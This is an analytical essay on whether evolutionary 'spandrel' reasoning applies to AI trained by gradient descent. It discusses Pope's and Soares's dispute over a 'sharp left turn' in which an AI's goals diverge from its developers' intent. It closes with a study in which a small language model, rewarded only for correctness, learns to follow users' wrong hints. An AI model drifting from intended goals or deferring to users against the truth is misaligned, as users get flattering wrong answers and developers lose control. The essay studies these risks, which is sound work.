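# How far reasoning about evolutionary byproducts applies to AI trained by gradient descent

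## Spandrels in biology and byproducts of AI training

In evolutionary biology, a spandrel, or byproduct, is a trait that exists as a side effect of other traits and that natural selection did not itself favour. For example, hearts spread among animals because they pump blood, and the sound of a heartbeat is a side effect of the pumping. The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould and the geneticist Richard Lewontin brought the word "spandrel" into biology with *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (1979), in which they accused their colleagues of finding a purpose for nearly every part of every organism.

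Some writers on artificial intelligence apply the same reasoning to AI models, which pick up many behaviours that no programmer wrote into them. They argue that if evolution produces byproducts, so does training. Others, including Quintin Pope in a 2023 essay, reply that gradient descent, the procedure used to train almost all current AI models, differs too much from natural selection for the inference to hold. Both sides rely on the biology, but the original biological argument is narrower than people often assume.

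### The argument from San Marco

The central dome of St Mark's in Venice rests on round arches. Where two arches meet at a right angle, they leave a tapering, three-cornered space below the dome. Gould and Lewontin call these four spaces spandrels. The spaces are a byproduct of setting a dome on arches, and mosaicists made use of them. Each contains an evangelist and, in the narrow part below him, a man pouring water who represents a biblical river. The pictures fit so well that a visitor could think the spaces were made for them.

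Gould and Lewontin think biologists regularly get this order backwards, a habit they call the adaptationist programme. A biologist following it splits an organism into separate traits and explains each as the best design for some job. If a trait looks badly designed, the biologist explains the shortfall as a trade-off with another well-designed trait. The biologist credits selection either way, so no outcome can count against that explanation.

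Their bluebird example shows the trouble. The researcher Barash put a stuffed male beside two nests while the resident males were away, once before the eggs were laid and twice afterwards. The returning males were most aggressive, towards both the dummy and their own mates, the first time. Barash read this as an adaptation against cuckoldry, since a male has less to fear once his eggs are in the nest. But perhaps the males recognised the dummy when they saw it again. Barash could have tested this by showing a male the dummy for the first time after laying, but he did not. Another team repeated the study on a related species, found no such aggression towards mates, and made up a further adaptive story to cover both results.

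Gould and Lewontin regard natural selection as the most important mechanism of evolution, but they want biologists to consider alternatives, such as chance or selection on some other part of the body. Their case draws on the claim that the body plan (*Bauplan* in German) limits which changes selection can make. Early stages of an embryo resist change because an error there disrupts everything that follows, so development comes in packages that evolution cannot easily take apart. They acknowledge that the organism's integration would hardly matter if selection could break any correlation between traits and tune each part separately, and the dispute over AI depends on much the same condition.

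### Dennett's objection

The philosopher Daniel Dennett objected to the architectural example. The structures in St Mark's are properly called pendentives, curved wedges of masonry that carry the dome. In *One Fan's Pratfalls* (1996), a reply to a hostile reviewer, he argues that if "spandrel" means a pendentive, then spandrels are not inevitable. Builders had other options, such as brackets or squinches (small arches across the corners of the square). *The Spandrels of San Marco, or Rather the Pendentives* credits these alternatives to him. Builders used pendentives because they work, which makes them adaptations. If "spandrel" means whatever fills the gap, then it is inevitable only in the trivial sense that something has to go there. Choosing what to put there is a design problem, which natural selection solves in living things.

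Gould (1997), in *The Exaptive Excellence of Spandrels as a Term and Prototype*, answered that he and Lewontin had meant the number and shape of the spaces. A builder who rests a dome on four arches will get four roughly triangular gaps, whatever the masonry inside them does. The gaps are necessary only given that design.

I find little in the quarrel that touches the biology.

Dennett accepts that organisms have undesigned features and historical accidents, and says everybody agrees on this. He disagrees with readers who think Gould refuted adaptationism. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* describes spandrels and constraints as now being normal textbook biology. The spandrel debate leaves one rule of evidence, that a trait's usefulness or elaborate fit does not settle why it arose, so each case has to be tested.

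Von Cramon-Taubadel, Scott and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on the human chin, one of the 1979 paper's examples. In *Is the human chin a spandrel?*, they measured 532 skulls with their jaws from 15 species and subspecies of ape, including humans. Human skulls and jaws had changed too fast since the last common ancestor with chimpanzees for chance alone to explain it. For each trait, the team then estimated the direction of selection on it and the direction in which it changed. Of nine measurements related to the chin, three changed as direct selection would predict, three showed no significant selection, and three changed in the opposite direction to the selection on them because of selection on other parts. The team concludes that the chin is largely a byproduct. The estimates depend on reconstructed ancestors, and the answer may also depend on how the trait is defined. As *Adaptationism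 and Trait Individuation* points out, "the chin" can mean a piece of bone or the shape of that bone.

### Selection of and selection for

The philosopher Elliott Sober introduced the terms "selection for" and "selection of" in 1984, and defines them again in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism* (2008). There is selection *for* a trait when having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. There is selection *of* a trait when the organisms that have it do better on average, for whatever reason.

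*From Toys to Games* (Luque, 2016) describes Sober's illustration, a children's toy that has four platforms, with wide holes in the top one and narrow holes in the bottom one. When the toy is shaken, only the smallest balls reach the lowest level, and those balls happen to be green. The toy has selected green balls, but it selected them for their size. Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, doubted that facts of this sort could support a theory of natural selection, because exactly the same balls have both traits. Sober replies that the two traits differ causally. This difference can also be tested, since a large green ball would get stuck and a small red one would fall through.

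A harmful trait can spread this way too. In his textbook *Philosophy of Biology*, Sober imagines zebras that are fast or slow, and resistant or vulnerable to a disease, with these fitnesses:

| | Resistant | Vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4 | 3 |
| Slow | 2 | 1 |

Resistance helps a zebra whether it is fast or slow. But if every fast zebra is vulnerable and every slow one is resistant, the fast zebras have a fitness of 3 and the slow ones 2, so vulnerability spreads through the herd along with speed. Biologists call this hitchhiking. The two traits may occur together because one gene affects both (pleiotropy), or because two genes sit close together on a chromosome and so pass to offspring together (linkage).

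An adaptation, by contrast, is a trait that spread because it helped its bearers reproduce. Whether a trait is an adaptation depends on its history, not its present use. Sea turtles dig nests with their forelegs, but forelegs are not an adaptation for digging nests, because turtles' ancestors had them long before any turtle nested on a beach.

### How natural selection and AI training work

Natural selection needs variation, differences in reproductive success, and inheritance. If some kinds of individual leave more offspring than others, and offspring resemble their parents, those kinds become more common. Mutation supplies new variants whether or not they help. Selection can happen without any individual dying early. Luque describes a computer game in which each blue ball becomes three every generation and each red ball becomes two. If the game starts with one of each, the fifth generation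 has 81 blue balls and 16 red, and blue has gone from half the population to 84 per cent.

Gradient descent has no population. It works on a single model, in effect a huge formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, often billions of them. The model processes a batch of examples, and a scoring rule turns its errors into one number, the loss. Calculus then gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter rose slightly. The training program moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and starts again with a new batch. In symbols:

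θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

Here θ is the list of parameters, L the loss, ∇L the list of rates (the gradient) and η the step size. Suppose the only parameter is w and the loss is (w − 3)². At w = 1 the loss is 4 and the gradient is −4, so a step size of 0.1 moves w to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. After enough steps w settles near 3. Because the batches are usually random samples, the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. Credit assignment means working out which parts of a system produced a good or bad result, and the gradient does this for each parameter.

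Language models typically go through this loop under two kinds of scoring. In pretraining, the examples are existing text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that follows in the text. The text itself supplies the targets, and the model gets better at predicting what people wrote.

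In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training material. It writes several answers to a prompt, and a person, a second model, or an automatic test such as running the code scores them. Only answers the model tries can earn a score. The update then makes higher-scoring answers more probable. In a simple version, each answer changes the parameters in proportion to (R − b)∇log p(y), where p(y) is the probability the model gave to answer y, R is that answer's score, and b is the average score. An answer that beats the average becomes more likely as a whole, so filler is reinforced along with the decisive step. RL resembles natural selection more closely than pretraining does, since outputs vary and the better-scoring ones become more common.

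### Two inferences about AI

The fact that a model behaves in some way does not show that training favoured that behaviour. Suppose RL rewards correct answers in mathematics, and the correct answers tend to be long because the model checks its work in them. Answers will get longer even if length does not affect the grade. A developer can check whether the grader rewards length itself by giving it short correct answers and long wrong ones, which separates length from correctness.

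Elephants rarely get cancer. In *The Elephant and the Spandrel*, Compton, Ågren and colleagues (2024) argue that the mechanisms responsible need not have evolved to suppress cancer, as researchers have tended to assume. BRCA2, a gene known for its role in breast cancer, has relatives in plants and fungi, where it takes part in the cell division that makes sex cells. Compton and colleagues propose that selection favoured general upkeep of the body's tissues and that low cancer rates were a byproduct, though this needs its own evidence. *Circular and unified analysis in network neuroscience* makes a similar point about brain recordings, using the heartbeat as an analogy. The sound of a heartbeat has intricate structure and predicts physical exertion, but neither makes it important to how a heart works.

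The diagnostic inference refutes a bad argument but doesn't establish another explanation, so training may still have favoured the behaviour. Whether the developers wanted the behaviour doesn't determine whether it is a byproduct. A pretrained model may produce insults because predicting insults in its training text lowered the loss, in which case the insults are not a byproduct, even if the developers didn't want them.

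The bolder, predictive inference is that training a model for one thing will also give it traits nobody requested. Biologists can sometimes quantify such forecasts. Gould and Lewontin cite a calculation from breeding experiments on mice in which selection on body size alone also enlarges the brain, with a slope of 0.35, so that a mouse 10 per cent heavier has a brain roughly 3.4 per cent bigger. That forecast was possible because someone had data on how the two traits vary together. Without such data, we can infer only that some unrequested trait will appear, which is far too little for anyone worried about a particular dangerous one.

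### Conditions for a lasting byproduct

For a byproduct to last, three things have to hold:

1. Coupling: something ties it to a trait that selection or training favours.
2. Low cost: it costs little under the scoring in use.
3. No later removal: nothing that happens afterwards breaks the tie or strips the trait out.

Sober's zebra example shows how these interact. Vulnerability to disease lowers a zebra's fitness by one point and slowness lowers it by two, so "little" means little compared with the favoured trait's benefit. Vulnerability lasts only while no zebra is both fast and resistant. If one such zebra appears in a herd of a thousand fast, vulnerable ones and breeds true, its descendants make up half the herd after about 24 generations, assuming the fitnesses are literal offspring numbers (Sober cares only about their order).

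Chance can also let a slightly harmful gene variant take over a population. Gould and Lewontin note that this is common when the population's size multiplied by the strength of selection is about one or less. In a population of a thousand, that includes variants with a disadvantage of one part in a thousand. A byproduct can also be a major feature. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* presents a model in which the large human brain is a byproduct of selection on ovarian follicles and slightly lowers fitness by the time it reaches modern size.

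How strongly AI training penalizes a habit depends on the scoring used at that stage. A habit that raises the loss in pretraining may bring no penalty under an RL grader that scores only final answers. Developers can also add a later round of training aimed at the habit itself.

Critics of the evolutionary comparison propose three differences that would make these conditions harder to meet. First, they say gradient descent assigns credit to each parameter, while natural selection acts on whole organisms. Second, AI models do not grow from embryos, so they lack the developmental constraints (limits or biases on which variants an organism's development can produce) that hold biological traits together. Third, the critics say training selects more strongly than evolution does, so it would eliminate even slightly harmful byproducts.

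## Quintin Pope's case against evolutionary analogies, and the replies

Pope wrote his essay to rebut a forecast by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts that an AI will at some point start to work well far outside its training, mastering fields such as physics and bioengineering. He calls this a sharp left turn. He expects the AI's alignment, meaning its pursuit of what its developers intend, to break down at the same moment.

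Soares's reason is that many kinds of training teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, while nothing comparable pulls its goals towards its developers' goals. He cites human evolution as a precedent. Natural selection favoured apes for inclusive genetic fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, counting copies carried by relatives. The apes ate because they were hungry and mated because they enjoyed it. Their descendants learned to reason about fitness, but they didn't adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. They also reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering. Soares knows that critics will credit culture for this leap and declines to argue the point, but Pope bases his essay on it.

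### How human abilities took off

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) agrees that human abilities jumped, but he thinks the jump came from a peculiarity of evolution that AI training lacks. The essay won first prize in a contest on views about AI run by the foundation Open Philanthropy.

In Pope's explanation, evolution is the outer optimizer, which shapes learners by changing the genes that build their brains. The learning inside each brain is the inner optimizer. When an animal dies, what it learned is lost, and its offspring start again with slightly different genes. Humans began passing some of their knowledge to the next generation, so it could accumulate at the pace of learning within brains rather than the slower pace of genetic change.

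Pope estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what a generation learns passes to the next, culture advances about 100,000 times faster than evolution. This assumes that one brain update adds as much useful information as one generation of natural selection. Pope thinks the assumption favors evolution, since brains probably learn more per step, but he has no measurement. Selection acts on a whole population, and if one generation of it added as much information as 1,000 brain updates, culture would be only about 120 times faster, which is still a large lead.

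In *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* (2023), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit disputes Pope's account of evolutionary history, pointing out that animals pass on much more than genes. Parents teach by example, hormones affect the young before birth, and beavers leave dams behind. In monkeys, about 10 per cent of the neurons in two regions of the cortex respond both when the monkey acts and when it watches another monkey do the same thing, which he interprets as machinery for imitation. If passing on knowledge offered such large gains, it is odd that none of these species made them.

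Kulveit suspects that something else changed first, perhaps that ideas became able to spread and evolve from brain to brain. This would have started a second evolutionary search, which found fire, symbolic language and trade. He imagines a 128-bit magic spell that raises the fitness of any ancestor who repeats it exactly. Our ancestors might have had plenty of capacity for copying each other but still lacked the spell. Progress would then have jumped when somebody discovered it.

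Pope answers that other animals already pass on as much learned information as their channels can carry. Suppose genes add g units of useful information per generation. A species that also hands down a fixed stock c of learned skills has gn + c after n generations, so its lead over a species with genes alone stays at c. Humans add a further k units every generation, which gives (g + k)n, and on Pope's figures k is about 100,000 times g. A commenter under Kulveit's post supports him with the example of stone tools, which by the commenter's account stayed functionally the same through 500,000 years of Neanderthals. But another commenter notes that *Homo sapiens* lived for most of its 300,000 years as hunter-gatherers with only gradually improving tools, and would date the real jump to farming, about 12,000 years ago. That delay is hard to explain if the human channel opened when our species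 began.

Pope claims that the leap required a huge store of wasted learning, whatever else it required, but he doesn't claim to know why humans in particular crossed the threshold. If he is right about the wasted learning, the gaps in the history matter less, because an AI industry without such a store could not repeat the leap. Kulveit doubts that AI training wastes so little. He says that if a user explains something new to GPT-4 and then opens a new chat, the explanation is lost. This is rather like the loss of an animal's learning when it dies, though on a much smaller scale.

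### Whether AI training could repeat the jump

Pope argues that developers use computing power quite differently from evolution. They get the most from training one large model, not millions of tiny ones with slightly different designs. Each new model starts from scratch, but it uses far more computing power than the last, so reusing the old computation would gain comparatively little. Researchers have tried two-level training with methods such as Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning, which used 10 to 40 times more computation on the inner level than on the outer. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner computation.

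For AI to repeat the human jump by the same mechanism, a developer would have to do three things:

1. Deliberately create an obvious inner optimizer whose own objective leaves out human values.
2. Give it billions of times more optimization power than the outer optimizer.
3. Let it run without supervision, limits or intervention from the outer optimizer.

In a long response published in October 2023, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that this list is stricter than the danger requires. An inner optimizer that appears by accident, he said, could do the same harm as a deliberate one. It would have to beat the outer process at the things that matter, but not necessarily by a factor of billions, and it could arise even under supervision if that supervision failed. Pope replied that he was listing what it would take to repeat the human mechanism, not every way for training to go wrong. That is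 a fair answer, but it narrows his result, because an AI that meets none of the three conditions could still jump in capability or turn out misaligned for some other reason.

In comments on the essay, Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, argued that the conditions could be met by treating the AI industry as the outer optimizer, since companies copy whatever does well on benchmarks, and each training run as an inner one. He added that some runs have objectives that leave out human values, and that some companies wait for a run to finish before they test the model properly. Pope replied that no developer will suddenly get 100,000 to a billion times more computing power than any before it. Byrnes thought this missed the point, because a better algorithm could produce a jump in capabilities without extra computing power. Pope agreed that such a jump was more likely, but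 said it would not involve the mechanism behind the jump in human capabilities.

In a later exchange under Pope's essay, one commenter asked whether the long chains of reasoning that models write out before answering now more or less meet the three conditions. Another replied that developers can train a model on the contents of its reasoning, whereas evolution cannot encode an animal's experiences in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps its parameters from one chain to the next, while every newborn brain starts afresh. But the second commenter expected developers to abandon readable reasoning eventually, because human language isn't the best format for every problem, and said this would make the contents harder to train on. Pope's human generation contains 1.2 billion updates, about 12,000 times the number of tokens in a 100,000-token chain.

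Pope still thinks fast progress could happen in two ways. AIs might contribute to AI research, which would speed up sharply once they contributed more than people do. Or AIs might seek out new training data, for instance by running biology experiments in very quick cycles. He expects either route to be less abrupt than the rise of culture and easier to study in advance. He also expects alignment methods to mostly keep working. He lists eight such methods and eleven technical advances and predicts no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 pairings, though he urges researchers to measure it. He considers the data route riskier, because a model that shapes its own training data could drift away from human values.

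Mowshowitz thinks both routes look very much like culture. He compares AIs that improve AI training to people working out how to teach, and AIs that gather training data to people preparing lessons for their children. Pope rates the similarity as low for improving training and moderate for gathering data. He adds that forecasters should model the causes at work in each process instead of using similarity as the test.

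Byrnes (2025), in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, makes a more serious objection. He thinks Pope explains how people transmit knowledge but not how they pick the good ideas and keep building on them. He argues that mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper would come out knowing more mathematics, with no new data from outside. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons in 100,000 years with basically the same brains. Byrnes defines the sharp left turn as the point at which AI gains this open-ended ability in every field, and in January 2025 he judged that public models did not have the ability to any significant degree. AI has since proved long-standing conjectures. But a proof checker can check the result in mathematics, so these proofs don't show how well a model judges ideas in law or military strategy, where no checker exists. Byrnes would bet on a transition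 more gradual than a single training run, perhaps lasting a couple of years.

His forecast doesn't depend on evolution. He agrees with Pope that the comparison is poor, and has argued so since *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021).

### Whether human history counts as evidence

Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the jump in human capabilities, and AI development lacks that mechanism, then the jump is essentially no evidence about the rate of AI progress, and forecasts have no reason to mention evolution at all. He imagines a car company, EVO-Inc., whose cars explode because the insane space clowns who run it use landmines as hubcaps. In his view, other carmakers would have nothing to learn from the explosions. Mowshowitz replies that if a major company really did this, we would learn a good deal about how far to trust companies.

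His main objection is a thought experiment. If civilization had taken millions of years of steady progress to reach its current level, and people consciously tried to maximize their genetic fitness, we would surely worry less about AI. The actual history must therefore raise our estimate of the danger, at least a little.

Pope answers that such a world is close to impossible and would overturn nearly everything he believes about optimization. He adds that Soares's argument works only if the human jump was likely given a general tendency towards jumps and unlikely without one. Pope thinks the jump was nearly certain either way, given how evolution works, so observing it isn't evidence for such a tendency. Mowshowitz agrees that this would follow if the jump was that inevitable, but he isn't convinced that it was.

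So a lot depends on how sure one is of Pope's explanation. Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Give 80 per cent credence to his explanation being complete, in which case human history is equally likely whether or not AI will jump (a likelihood ratio of 1). Give the other 20 per cent to a general tendency, under which human history is three times as likely if AI will jump (a ratio of 3). Assume too that, if AI will not jump, human history is equally likely under both explanations. The combined ratio is:

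0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4

Someone who initially assigns a 20 per cent probability to an AI jump has odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 1.4 gives odds of 0.35, or a probability of about 26 per cent.

Pope would reject the last assumption, since he thinks evolution made the human jump nearly certain. Suppose the human jump has a probability of 1 under his explanation, whether or not AI will jump, and under the general tendency a probability of 0.9 if AI will jump and 0.3 if not. The combined ratio is then 0.98/0.86, or about 1.14, which raises the probability of an AI jump only from 20 to 22 per cent. Calling the human jump "no evidence" is therefore too strong for anyone with some doubt about Pope's explanation, but "not much evidence" may well be right.

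### Human values and separate training runs

Soares also forecast that alignment would fail, based on the gap between human desires and genetic fitness. Pope disputed that inference in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI: inner alignment* (2022). He argued that evolution is weak evidence about how an AI's values will turn out, and that learning within a human lifetime is a better guide. He returns to this argument in the 2023 essay.

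A brain keeps learning throughout life, so someone born today learns from modern experiences. Ancestral and modern humans are therefore separate training runs of one design on different data, and we should expect them to behave differently. People often describe humans instead as a single model that evolution trained in the ancestral environment and that misbehaved when deployed in the modern one. But the difference between ancestral and modern behavior doesn't show how a single trained model will behave when its inputs change.

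This did little to reassure Mowshowitz, because developers will also keep training new systems on new data with new methods. His complaint baffled Pope, who said that programmers affect a model only through training and asked where else its values could come from.

Soares and his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky returned to the evolutionary argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* reports their view that superintelligent AI built with anything like current techniques would kill everyone. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they use squirrels to explain why training may not instil the intended goal. Squirrels that hoarded nuts by instinct survived more winters, and evolution was far more likely to produce that instinct than a deliberate plan to pass on genes. Gradient descent, they argue, likewise amplifies whatever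 seems to perform well. Soares gave a human example on the podcast Clearer Thinking. A taste for sweet and fatty food once led people to eat healthily, but after they invented foods such as Oreos, the small gap between what they pursued and what was good for them became large.

This version doesn't need an inner optimizer with a billionfold advantage, so Pope's account of the human jump doesn't refute it. His point about training runs partly weakens it. An adult who lives on Oreos has spent a lifetime learning in a world that sells them, but the sweet tooth evolved before Oreos existed and responds at the first bite. Pope is right that each generation is a new run if the trained system is the adult with all their habits. But if it is the innate reward system, evolution shaped it in one environment and it now operates in another.

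Byrnes builds his preferred analogy around that innate reward system. A demigod called Ev designs humans 100,000 years ago, much as a programmer writes code, and wants them to have high genetic fitness. She gives them pain, hunger and a liking for sugar, tests them in Africa with good results, and leaves. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games, contraceptives, and people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she designed. The outcome surprises her even though she chose every drive deliberately. Byrnes expects programmers to get similar surprises from AIs that invent new options for themselves. He grants that developers can supervise their AIs, which Ev didn't do, but he doubts they will keep up.

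Some writers deny that evolution failed here. According to Byrnes, Jacob Cannell and Katja Grace reply that people still have children and may yet colonize the universe. A commenter on Kulveit's post compares about 8 billion humans with at most 300,000 chimpanzees. But Soares's claim was about what people want, and population size doesn't show that they want genetic fitness.

Other critics would compare gradient descent to selective breeding instead of natural selection. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* makes this case against the book. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had already suggested that a breeding programme run by careful, friendly and very clever humans would plausibly break down only far beyond current human abilities. Breeding is a better comparison in one respect, since developers choose what to reward and can watch the results. But breeders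 get side effects too. Mice bred for body size, for example, can be expected to have larger brains. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* argues that the analogy should be dropped entirely because researchers can now observe how trained models handle unfamiliar inputs, and that even poor evidence of this kind is better than the analogy.

### What the two-level argument implies for byproducts

Pope's 2023 essay relies on the distinction between the two levels of learning. It contains no argument about spandrels or about gradient descent assigning credit to each parameter. The best-known examples in the dispute aren't spandrels. A sweet tooth, for example, is an adaptation, because it spread by leading our ancestors to food. It does harm now because the food has changed.

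Byproducts can arise without two levels of optimization. Sober's toy sorts balls by size and ends up selecting green ones because the balls of that size happen to be green, though nothing in the toy learns. Similarly, a model that learns to write long answers because the correct ones happened to be long acquires the habit through a single level of optimization. Pope could be right about everything in the essay, and a habit could still last through training if it was tied to something useful, did little harm to performance, and later training didn't correct it.

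If Pope is right, AI training lacks one source of unwanted traits. Evolution could influence behaviour only through genes, and it couldn't intervene when a person learned something that lowered their fitness. Gradient descent changes the parameters that produce the behaviour, so it pushes directly against a habit that raises the loss during training. That advantage would shrink with the kind of AI Byrnes expects, which keeps learning after its developers stop training it.

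In a later comment that bears more directly on byproducts, Pope also argues that "white-box" optimization, which works on a system's internals, controls the system better than "black-box" optimization, even when nobody understands those internals. A procedure that can adjust every parameter might be able to remove an unwanted habit and keep the skill that came with it.

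## Whether assigning credit to each parameter prevents byproducts

Sober's zebra example illustrates what assigning credit to each parameter could achieve. Vulnerability to disease spread through the herd because natural selection acts on whole zebras, and every fast zebra was vulnerable. Suppose instead that speed and resistance are two parameters of a model scored by the same table, so that its score is 1 + 2 × speed + resistance. The gradient of the score is (2, 1), so a training step raises both parameters, even though no fast, resistant zebra has ever lived.

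A gene that does nothing can spread if it sits close to a useful one. By contrast, a parameter with no effect on the loss has a gradient of zero, so plain gradient descent doesn't change it. If a circuit raises the loss, a single step can weaken the circuit, its inputs and its connections to the output together. Pope's claim about white-box optimization is most convincing here. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) similarly suggest in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* that gradient training concentrates its changes in the parts of a language model that matter for the task, and so interferes less with what the model could already do.

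In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) writes the change in a set of values, under either natural selection or gradient descent, as a matrix M times a list of forces f, leaving aside noise and momentum. Each force is the slope of performance with respect to one value. In natural selection, M holds the variances and covariances of traits in the population, so a force on one trait also moves any trait that varies with it. In plain gradient descent, M has the step size along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else, so a force on one parameter moves no other parameter. The critics are right that gradient descent prevents this kind of hitchhiking between parameters.

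### Traits that share parameters

But people care about what a model does, and one parameter usually affects many behaviours. A model with two parameters shows the problem. Its output is f(x) = w·φ(x), where w holds the parameters and φ(x) is a pair of numbers describing the input. The training input x has φ(x) = (1, 1) and a target of 1. A second input, x′, has φ(x′) = (1, 0) and never appears in training. The parameters start at (0, 0), and the loss is half the squared error, ½(f(x) − 1)².

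At the start the gradient is (f(x) − 1)φ(x) = (−1, −1). A step size of 0.1 moves w to (0.1, 0.1), which gives:

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2

f(x′) = 0.1

The output at x′ has risen although no training example required it. Gradient descent gave each parameter the right credit for the error at x, but the first parameter also feeds into the output at x′. After enough steps, w settles at (0.5, 0.5), where f(x) is 1 and f(x′) is 0.5. The loss and its gradient are now zero, so gradient descent leaves the byproduct in place.

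Biologists have an equation for the same effect in breeding, due to Russell Lande:

Δz̄ = Gβ

Here z̄ lists the average values of the traits, β lists how strongly selection acts directly on each one, and G contains their genetic variances and covariances. Suppose the first trait has a genetic variance of 2, the second has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 1. If selection acts only on the first trait, with a strength of 0.1, the first trait changes by 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 and the second by 1 × 0.1 = 0.1. The change in the second trait is a correlated response, as is the increase in brain size in mice bred for body size.

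The numbers match those of the model because a gradient step has the same form. For a small step of size η on input x, the output at another input changes by:

Δf(x′) ≈ −η × (∂L/∂f(x)) × (∇f(x)·∇f(x′))

The last factor, the overlap, measures how much the two outputs depend on the same parameters, and it takes the place of the genetic covariance. In the example it is (1, 1)·(1, 0) = 1, while the overlap of x with itself is 2. The formula is exact for this simple model. For a neural network it holds approximately when steps are small, and the overlaps change during training. Unlike genetic covariances, which come from differences among individuals, the overlaps come from the structure of one model.

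To remove the byproduct, a developer can add x′ to the training data with a target of 0. Only w = (0, 1) fits both targets, so training moves the weights to that value, and the model still gives the correct answer at x. A breeder can similarly select for the first trait with a strength of 0.2 and against the second with a strength of 0.2. The first then changes by 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the second by 0.2 − 0.2 = 0. In both cases, somebody has to know about the byproduct and train or select against it. Even then, adding x′ would fail if φ(x′) were also (1, 1), because the model would have to give both inputs the same output and would settle on 0.5.

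### Credit in reinforcement learning

Pretraining supplies a target for every token, while RL that grades whole answers supplies one number for perhaps thousands of tokens. In the simple update (R − b)∇log p(y), log p(y) is a sum over all the tokens in the answer, so every token gets the same multiplier, R − b. The gradient still gives each parameter's effect on the probability of the answer, but not its effect on whether the answer is correct. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan et al., 2025) describes proper credit assignment to individual tokens as difficult and possibly unhelpful.

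In a small batch, an update can reinforce a habit by chance. If only one of eight answers is correct and it happens to contain a joke, the update makes the joke more probable too. Over many batches such accidents mostly cancel, because the joke also appears in wrong answers. But updates keep reinforcing a habit that regularly accompanies good answers, as length did in the mathematics example.

This kind of training is also mathematically close to natural selection. Biologists describe selection among competing types with the replicator equation, in which a type's share grows in proportion to how far its fitness exceeds the average. *Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (2019) explains that selection moves these shares along the natural gradient, which accounts for how much the probabilities themselves change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional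 Policies* (2026) shows that reward training with the natural gradient follows the replicator equation, while ordinary gradient training follows a "warped" version.

Gradient training can amplify byproducts that natural selection would leave unchanged. Suppose one style of correct answer starts out twice as common as another, and both earn the same reward. The replicator equation, which models natural selection, keeps the ratio at two to one. If each answer has its own parameter, ordinary gradient training widens the gap, because the more common style gets more of the updates.

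### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that tracks the average of any trait under selection, and it applies to a model's outputs as well as to animals. Suppose output i makes up a share pᵢ of everything the model produces, and sᵢ measures how much of the trait it has. The average is T = Σpᵢsᵢ. An update multiplies each share by a factor ωᵢ, so the new average is Σpᵢωᵢsᵢ. Writing E for the average over the old outputs, the change is:

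ΔT = E[ωs] − E[s]

The new shares must still add up to 1, so E[ω] = 1, and E[s] is the same as E[ω]E[s]. The right-hand side is then the definition of a covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

If the trait score of a given output also changes, the equation has a second term, E[ωΔs]. Biologists call the covariance the selection term and E[ωΔs] the transmission term, which covers offspring that differ from their parents.

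For example, suppose half of a model's outputs are correct, and a trait appears in 80 per cent of the correct ones and 40 per cent of the incorrect ones. It appears in 60 per cent overall. Training then raises the correct share to 60 per cent without changing the mix within either group. Correct outputs have ω = 0.6/0.5 = 1.2 and incorrect ones have ω = 0.4/0.5 = 0.8, which gives:

E[ωs] = 0.5 × 1.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.64

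ΔT = 0.64 − 0.60 = 0.04

The trait has gone from 60 to 64 per cent, and would have done so whether it helped the model find correct answers or merely occurred alongside them. A covariance contains no information about causes, so the Price equation can't distinguish selection for a trait from selection of it.

### Trait hitchhiking in language models

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, applied the Price equation to RL. They call a trait a hitchhiker if training amplifies or suppresses it by changing which outputs are probable, even though the reward function doesn't explicitly target it.

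The researchers first simulated 512 prompts, each with 16 possible answers, and gave every answer its own adjustable parameter. A hidden quality determined an answer's chance of earning a reward. A trait was correlated with quality but, by design, had no effect on the reward. When the correlation was positive, the trait spread as a true hitchhiker, and when it was negative, the trait declined. Because the answers share no parameters, rewarding whole outputs is enough to produce a byproduct even without the overlaps in the earlier example.

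In their first experiment on a language model, they trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small model, on arithmetic questions with four options. In five conditions, each prompt included a user's suggested answer, which was right 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90 per cent of the time, depending on the condition. A sixth condition had no suggestions. The reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. Each condition had three runs of 100 updates, with 16 new questions per update and eight answers per question.

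To measure deference to the user, the researchers asked the model 512 further questions twice, with a different wrong hint each time. They recorded how much more often it chose a particular wrong option when the hint recommended it. Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time ended up following almost every wrong hint. In the other three conditions, changing the hint had almost no effect by the end of training. The Price estimate came within 0.033 of the measured change in every condition, on a scale where 1 means always copying the hint.

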